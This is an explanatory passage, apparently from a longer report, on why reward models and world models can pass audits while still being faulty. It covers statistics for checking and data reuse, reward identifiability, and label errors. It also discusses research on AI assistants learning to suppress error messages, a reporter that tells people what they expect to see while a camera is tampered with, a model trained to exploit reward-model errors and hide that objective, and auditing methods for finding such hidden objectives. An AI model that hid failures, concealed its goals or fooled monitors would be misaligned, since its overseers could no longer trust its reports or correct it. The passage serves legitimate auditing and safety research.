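| Accuracy on open trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also became less accurate on open questions and more confident. A developer who tracked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed these changes and called the penalty a success. Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution". They argue that reward models score confident wording higher, so a policy that can no longer increase its reward through length does so through confidence instead. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence at about their original levels, so the penalty caused the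 change.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the harm. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, 15 from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence. The researchers did not test whether the policy received more reward for confidence, and the penalty may have damaged the answers in some other way. Sycophancy did not change significantly. With four seeds, the interval for trivia accuracy at the highest penalty runs from 29% to 52%. The experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts.

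Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of test answers can't distinguish a real repair from a harmful one. In their construction, a reward model adds up length, confidence and quality, although only quality matters, and the repair removes length. All three features have a standard deviation of 1 and follow a normal distribution in the starting policy's answers. After training with a KL penalty of strength β, the repair has changed average quality by

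change in quality = −(correlation of length and quality) / β.

With β = 1, a correlation of −0.5 gives a gain of 0.5, and a correlation of +0.5 gives an equal loss. Average confidence changes by the same rule, using its own correlation with length. These correlations are properties of the starting policy, so the test answers and every score computed from them are identical in both cases, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of each answer.

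The researchers recommend using the repaired reward model for best-of-N selection or a short training run, with at least two different starting policies. The developer should then measure quality, length, confidence and sycophancy. The researchers surveyed 30 published repair methods, and none of the publications included enough information to rule out substitution.

They also retested an earlier repair that fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it. On general requests, the average correlation between score and length across all prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, which best-of-N compares, it rose from 0.103 to 0.116. On school mathematics, the accuracy of answers selected by the AllenAI model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

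### Checking until something passes

Running every check again after each repair can produce failures even when the model is correct. A correct model given 40 independent checks at the 5% level will fail 40 × 0.05 = 2 of them on average, and the chance that it fails at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. It will fail five or more only about 5% of the time, so five failures would be a reason to look for a real fault.

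Prasad limited false alarms with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For 40 checks, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.10 × k/40. The checks with the k smallest p-values count as failures, and on average no more than 10% of the reported failures are false alarms. A single failure needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less, but if there are four, the largest can be up to 0.01.

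The opposite error is to keep retraining a model until it passes. Suppose a faulty model has an 80% chance of failing a check. If the developer retrains it ten times without removing the fault, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

Held-out data also become less reliable when developers use earlier results to choose the next model. Suppose a developer has 1,000 held-out pairs and 100 scorers that pick winners at random. The developer tests each scorer, reverses those that were right less than half the time, and combines all 100 by majority vote. The combined scorer will be right on about 60% of the held-out pairs but only 50% of new ones. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes this feedback loop. If the models are fixed in advance, the error in the held-out scores grows only with the square root of (log k)/n, for k models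 and n examples. If each model may depend on earlier scores, the guarantee on that error becomes useless once k reaches n.

That is a worst case, and results in practice have often been better. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes new test sets that researchers built for the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10 after years of heavy use. Scores generally dropped, but models that did better on the old sets also did better on the new ones. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) cites a similar result for classification competitions on the website Kaggle. This is good evidence that large benchmarks can stay useful after many ordinary submissions. It is weaker evidence that a small audit set can stay useful when the individual failures it reveals guide each repair.

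Gelman and colleagues accept that their workflow uses data more than once. If the data had looked different, the analyst might have kept the first model, and the final probabilities don't account for this. For example, their 2020 election forecast gave Joe Biden a 99% chance of winning the national vote. They looked for a reason because this seemed too high, and might not have looked otherwise. They found real bugs, and the figure fell to 98%.

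They reply that their workflow does not search for the best-fitting model. The analyst has to understand and justify each change, and should combine plausible models where possible instead of picking one. They argue that a model which has survived severe tests is often "more trustworthy than a preregistered model that has not been tested at all". Gabry and colleagues add that an extension should stay centred on the previous model, so that the model moves far from it only if the data support the change.

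This is a good defence of careful revision, but it doesn't cover a developer who trains 20 repaired reward models and keeps the one with the best benchmark score. That is the kind of search Gelman and colleagues say they avoid.

The safest remedy is fresh data for each round, though it is expensive. By a formula in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019), measuring the accuracy of 40 successive models to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence in all 40 results together, takes

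40 × ln(2 × 40 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.02²) ≈ 369,000

examples. If the developer had fixed all 40 models in advance, one set of about 9,200 would be enough. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) offers a compromise, an algorithm that limits what each answer reveals about the held-out set so that developers can safely reuse it many more times.

Auditors who can't collect fresh data for every round can keep one set untouched until the final model is ready. They can also register the pass rule for each check before running it, as Singh did in the ANYmal audit, where one such rule led to the withdrawal of a claim. The report should count every check and every repaired version, including those the developer abandoned, because a reader can't interpret two failures without knowing whether they came from 4 checks or 40.

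## Faults that pass every check

Some faults survive an audit because the auditor chose a poor statistic, sampled too few extreme cases or tested only for coherence, as with the generated game models that were valid but wrong. A better check could find these faults. No comparison of the model with the data can reveal the others, because the two agree and both omit what matters or are wrong about it.

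### Rewards that fit the same choices

Checks against human choices test only the differences between scores, so they can't detect a reward model that adds 4 points to every answer to a medical question. The addition does no harm in best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning, which compare answers to the same question. But if a company sends every answer that scores below 3 to a human reviewer, bad medical answers will skip the review even though the model passed every check.

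Such additions can also mislead an auditor. Lamparth and colleagues point out that the additions change a common measure of how much a reward model relies on a feature, without changing the policy the model produces. Suppose a reward model adds 2 points to every answer to a question that calls for an essay. Essays are long, so long answers will score higher across all questions, even if length makes no difference between two answers to the same question. Comparing only answers to the same question avoids this false alarm.

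Tasks with many steps leave more room for ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what people's comparisons of complete runs can determine about the reward for each step. They assume unlimited data and choices that follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Even then, the data can't distinguish a reward r(s, a, s′) for moving from state s to s′ by action a from

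r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count less, and Φ is a function of the state with the same value at the start of every run. The added terms cancel from step to step, so every run's total changes by the same amount. Ignoring γ, a cleaning robot could earn 5 points for entering the kitchen and lose them on leaving, and no total would change if all runs start and end outside the kitchen. This ambiguity is harmless because the best policy stays the same.

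The checks also miss a more serious kind of fault, which involves events that never happen in the data. Suppose the recordings of the robot come from a flat without stairs. One reward function gives −100 for falling downstairs and another gives +100, but they agree on everything that can happen in the flat, so they predict every human choice equally well. Bayes' rule multiplies their prior probabilities by the same factor, so more recordings from the flat never change the odds between them. The difference matters once the robot moves to a house with stairs.

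Demonstrations can fail to determine a reward even when the new environment has the same actions and possible results as the old one. An expert's actions depend on the average reward of each action, not on how much each possible result contributes to it. Suppose a shortcut is equally likely to lead to a dry street or a flooded one. A reward of 4 for dry and 0 for flooded has the same average, 2, as the reverse. In a city where the street is dry 90% of the time, the shortcut's average reward is 3.6 under the first reward and 0.4 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the probabilities of the results differ between two environments, a reward that fits the first perfectly can give an action any average value in the second. The proof requires rewards that depend on an action's result as well as the action itself.

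The best response is to collect a different kind of data. Here, asking people to compare a run that ended in the dry street with one that ended in the flooded street would settle the question. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources reduces ambiguity if each resolves some ambiguity that the other leaves. They also find that most sources have similar gaps within one environment, so data from several environments may help more.

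Human inconsistency can also help reveal how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose outcomes A, B and C are worth either 0, 1 and 3 points or 0, 1 and 1.5 points. If people always chose the better outcome, their choices between these outcomes would be the same in both cases. The difference matters because a coin toss between A and C is worth 1.5 points in the first case and 0.75 in the second, so it beats a certain B only in the first. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people choose C over B 88% of the time in the first case and 62% in the second, so the frequencies distinguish the two cases. This information is only as reliable as the formula, and real people may make mistakes in other patterns.

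Much of the remaining ambiguity doesn't matter if a developer learns a reward and uses it in the same environment. An auditor therefore needs to know where the reward model will be used before deciding whether two rewards that fit the data equally well are interchangeable.

### When the labels are wrong too

A reward model can pass a predictive check by reproducing its annotators' mistakes. Suppose each of 1,000 held-out pairs contains a cautious right answer and a confident wrong one, and annotators choose the wrong one 600 times. A reward model that gives the wrong answer a 60% chance of being chosen passes the check. A model that is better at identifying correct answers, and gives the wrong one only a 10% chance, fails because it predicts 100 wrong choices, 500 fewer than the annotators made.

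World models can inherit errors from their reference data in the same way. ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds, so a weather network that reproduced it perfectly would underestimate them too, but would still look accurate on held-out ERA5 data.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a common source of such mistakes, which is that people judge an AI's work without seeing all of it. In the paper's main example, an AI assistant has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, software for running calculations on graphics chips. A person judges the assistant from a log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the person can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or tried it, failed and suppressed the error message.

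Suppose a person values a visible failure at −5, a skipped installation at 0 and a hidden failure at −8. If they put the chance that a silent log hides a failure at 10%, they value the log at −0.8, which is better than −5. A reward model that learns from this person's choices will therefore favour suppressing errors. The person would prefer the visible failure only if they put the chance of a hidden one above 62.5%.

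More suspicion doesn't always help. If CUDA is unlikely to install at all, the best choice may be to skip it, but this produces a silent log, which a suspicious person dislikes. Lang and colleagues simulated a case where the installation succeeded 10% of the time and the person put the chance of a hidden failure at 90%. Ordinary training led the assistant to attempt the installation openly, although skipping it was better.

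In deceptive inflation, a policy raises its apparent quality while making people overestimate its real quality more. In overjustification, a policy gives up real quality to stop people from underestimating it. For example, a doctoral student overjustifies by spending a whole meeting with an adviser on the details of last week's work. The adviser ends up well informed, but they have no time left to plan the next step.

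Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur if the policy that looks best to people isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best. The comparison is with the truly best policy. The proof assumes that what people see depends only on what happened, without chance, and that the reward model has unlimited comparisons. It rests on a simple identity:

apparent quality − true quality = average overestimate − average underestimate.

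The policy that looks best has higher apparent quality and lower true quality than the policy that is actually best, so apparent quality minus true quality is larger for it. Its average overestimate must therefore be larger, its average underestimate smaller, or both.

A developer who knows what people saw and what they believed about what they didn't see can include both in the reward model. In four simulated versions of the installation task, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the person's limited view found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck, because the choices in that case didn't fully determine the reward.

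The same ambiguity explains the failure. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppresses errors. The person's choices therefore reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. If the person thinks they are equally likely, a value of 10 for each fits the choices exactly as well as 0 for success with errors shown and 20 for success with errors suppressed. Only the second pair assigns a higher value to suppressing errors, and even a perfect model of the person's beliefs can't rule it out.

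In practice, nobody knows those beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward, provided the ambiguity is zero. They also mention combining many cheap judgements with a few expensive ones from people who see everything. An auditor can do this on a small scale by giving experts 200 held-out pairs with complete records. If the experts reverse 30 of the original choices, about 15% of the labels are doubtful, with a standard 95% interval of roughly 10% to 20%. The experts may share some of the annotators' mistakes, so this figure is probably an underestimate, though not a strict lower bound.

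### Small errors before training, large losses after

A reward model can also be accurate on nearly every answer in a sound test set and still lead to a bad policy. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove a bound that explains how. They measure a policy by its average true quality minus the KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The regret is the difference on this measure between the policy trained with the reward model and the best one possible. It satisfies

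regret ≤ (1 / 2β) × C × Var(error),

where β is the strength of the penalty and Var(error) is the variance of the reward model's errors on the labelled answers. The coverage factor C compares the labelled answers with the policies that training could produce. It is the largest factor by which an answer can be more common under the trained policy, the ideal policy or any policy on a path between them than it was among the labelled answers. The theorem requires that the labels could have covered every answer the starting policy can write, and that training finds the exact optimum for the reward model.

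The error term can be tiny while C is huge. In an example based on theirs, a good answer has a true quality of 0 and a bad one has −1, but the reward model scores them 0 and +1. The starting policy writes a bad answer one time in 1,000. The reward model's mean squared error on that policy's answers is only 0.004, and a sample of 500 answers has a 61% chance of containing no bad ones.

| Strength of the penalty, β | Bad answers after training |
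|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 96% |

The reward model and its measured error are the same in every row. At β = 0.1, training has made bad answers 957 times as common, so C is 957 and the bound on the regret is about 19 points. The actual regret is about 1.6 points, so the bound is loose, but it correctly shows that a measured error of 0.004 guarantees very little.

Labelling more answers from the starting policy works badly here, because training shifts the policy toward the bad answers that nobody has labelled. Suppose there are 100 bad answers, all equally likely, and each label corrects only the score of its own answer. With β = 0.1, a formula from Dandapanthula and colleagues implies that after 71,000 labels, the trained policy will, with 95% probability, still write bad answers at least 73% of the time.

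A proposed method called envelope sampling chooses which answers to label. For each answer, it computes the highest probability that training could give that answer under any possible true reward within a set distance of the current reward model. It then samples answers in proportion to those probabilities, which makes the worst-case coverage factor as small as possible. In the example, about 1,500 labels would be enough to find all 100 bad answers with 95% probability, and the retrained policy would almost never write one.

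A real reward model usually generalises from a labelled answer to similar ones, so the advantage may be smaller in practice. The method also assumes that the true reward lies within the chosen distance of the reward model, and Dandapanthula and colleagues admit that this usually can't be verified. Still, in their tests on clinical notes and on a controlled sycophancy task, correcting the reward model with envelope samples reduced reward hacking, while correcting it with answers from the starting policy did not, as predicted.

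An older remedy is to repeat the cycle of training and labelling, which also shifts the labelled data towards the answers that a new policy writes. Each round needs a new batch of human labels and another training run.

### The diamond and the camera

A world model can predict every measurement correctly and still leave out the fact that people care about. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary vault that contains a diamond. An AI controls the vault's machinery. It uses a world model to predict what a camera in the vault would show after each of many sequences of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted picture people like.

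Some of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The world model correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond on its pedestal. A replay of the recording confirms the prediction, the intervals have the right coverage, and changing the action changes the predicted picture as it should. Every check compares one picture with another, so none of them can detect that the diamond is gone.

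Christiano and colleagues recommend using many independent sensors, which would help. But a sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool all of them, and developers would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI.

The developers would rather get the answer from the world model itself. To predict what the camera will show after someone tampers with it, the model has to account for the tampering in its calculations. A second network, called a reporter, could read those calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The developers would train the reporter on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer and hope that it also answers correctly in complicated ones.

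Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. The direct translator answers from the world model's information about the room. The human simulator gives the answer a person would reach after seeing the video and the actions. In simple cases the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. When the tampering is too clever for a person to notice, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

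Mistakes in the labels make this worse. Suppose people answer 20 of 10,000 training questions wrongly. A perfect human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator matches 9,980. Training would favour the human simulator, and so would an auditor who compared the two on held-out labels.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a later proposal that uses pairs of situations with identical pictures. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. The human simulator has to give the same answers in both, but the direct translator can give different ones. Developers could therefore reward reporters whose answers change when the picture doesn't. This rules out a pure human simulator, but it doesn't guarantee true answers, because a reporter that followed some irrelevant detail of the world model's calculations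 would also change its answers.

A less ambitious option is to open the vault after a random sample of plans. If 300 inspections all find the diamond, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1% on the theft rate for plans of that kind. The bound doesn't cover more complicated plans that the AI might find later.

### The blind auditing game

Someone who plants a fault can train the model so that ordinary queries don't reveal it. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, discusses how a model may act differently when it recognises a test. An auditor may therefore need evidence beyond the model's answers, such as its training data and internal activity.

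*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that was trained at Anthropic on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors. It also began to exploit the other five, as well as new ones that it read about in a prompt. It had therefore learned a general objective, to do whatever it represented reward models as scoring highly. Further training taught it not to disclose this objective.

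Four teams investigated the model without knowing anything about the objective. The plan allowed about three days, but the team with the least access got about two. The model had an odd behaviour: it ended poems with verses about the poem itself. To succeed, a team had to trace this behaviour to the 52 supposed reward-model errors and identify more than 90% of them.

| Team | Access | How it found the invented documents | Time worked | Total researcher-hours |
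|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Features in the model's internal activity | 1.5 hours | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Partly written answers, then internal features | 11 hours | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Partly written answers, then a keyword search | 6 hours | 10 |
| 4 | Questions to the model only | Did not find them | More than 14 hours | More than 70 |

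A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activity into features, many of which respond to one recognisable subject. One researcher produced Team 1's result by giving the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and inspecting the features that became active. One of these features responded to documents about reward-model errors. Teams 2 and 3 wrote the start of an answer for the model, phrased as private notes, and let the model continue. Some continuations mentioned chocolate or reward models. Team 3 never used the model's weights in practice.

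Team 4 identified less than 15% of the behaviours. The task was possible with questions alone, because the model would list all 52 errors if asked about the invented Oxford study that described them, but the team didn't know about the study. Without the training data, the team also couldn't rule out that someone had trained each odd behaviour into the model directly.

The fastest result could have been reached without interpretability. Marks and colleagues later ran a simple search by meaning on the training data, using Team 1's sentence as the query, and one of the invented documents ranked 20th. A person could have read that far in minutes. When the auditor started instead from an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with misplaced chocolate, the model's internal features often led to the documents where the search failed.

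The clearest difference between the successful teams and Team 4 was access to the training data, though Team 4 also had no weights and consisted of outside researchers. Because most conditions had only one team, the game can't show how much each kind of access helped. The game was probably easier than a real audit in one respect, because about one in 10,000 of the supplied pretraining documents stated the secret outright. A real reward model's bias may come from thousands of small tendencies in people's choices that no document describes. The teams also audited a policy, so the game doesn't show how well their methods would work on a reward model or world model.

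Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training in December with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and released the model and its data. Their model revealed less about the errors than the original did. In the original study, asking the model to write the user's side of a conversation revealed information about the errors in 1.2% of samples, and asking it to complete a description of the assistant did so in 11.4%. In the replication, both rates were close to zero after the final round of training. An automated questioner also failed to uncover the errors almost every time, even when it was given the errors to ask about.

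Looking inside the model was more promising. Among the 20 most active features on the token that introduces the assistant's answer, Sheshadri and colleagues found one that responded when the model exploited several of the errors, for example by adding a country's population or recommending a film. It also responded to the invented documents, even though the sparse autoencoder had never trained on them, so this test lacked one of the original game's advantages. But in the unmodified Llama the feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text, so an auditor might not have recognised its meaning. Sheshadri and colleagues ran no auditing game and say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team.

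Tools that use a model's internal activity have had mixed results in later tests. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI agent looked for hidden behaviours in many models, and the best tools for questioning a model beat every internal tool. The internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models trained on invented documents, but made little difference on another group trained in a different way.

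Questioning a model works best when its written reasoning reveals the fault. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in medical language models and measured how often their written reasoning openly used the bias when they gave a biased answer. This rate had a correlation of 0.79 with the success of audits that relied on questions alone. Finding nothing through questions is therefore least reassuring when the model's reasoning rarely shows why it chose an answer.

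If the auditor also has the model from before its final training, comparing the two versions' output probabilities can narrow the search. *Diff Mining* (2026) did this for a model that had the same 52 planted errors and had been trained further to hide them. The words that stood out included "chocolate", "Kotlin", a programming language that features in one of the errors, and "AI", the theme connecting all the errors. A bias that both versions share, such as one inherited from pretraining, would cancel out in this comparison.
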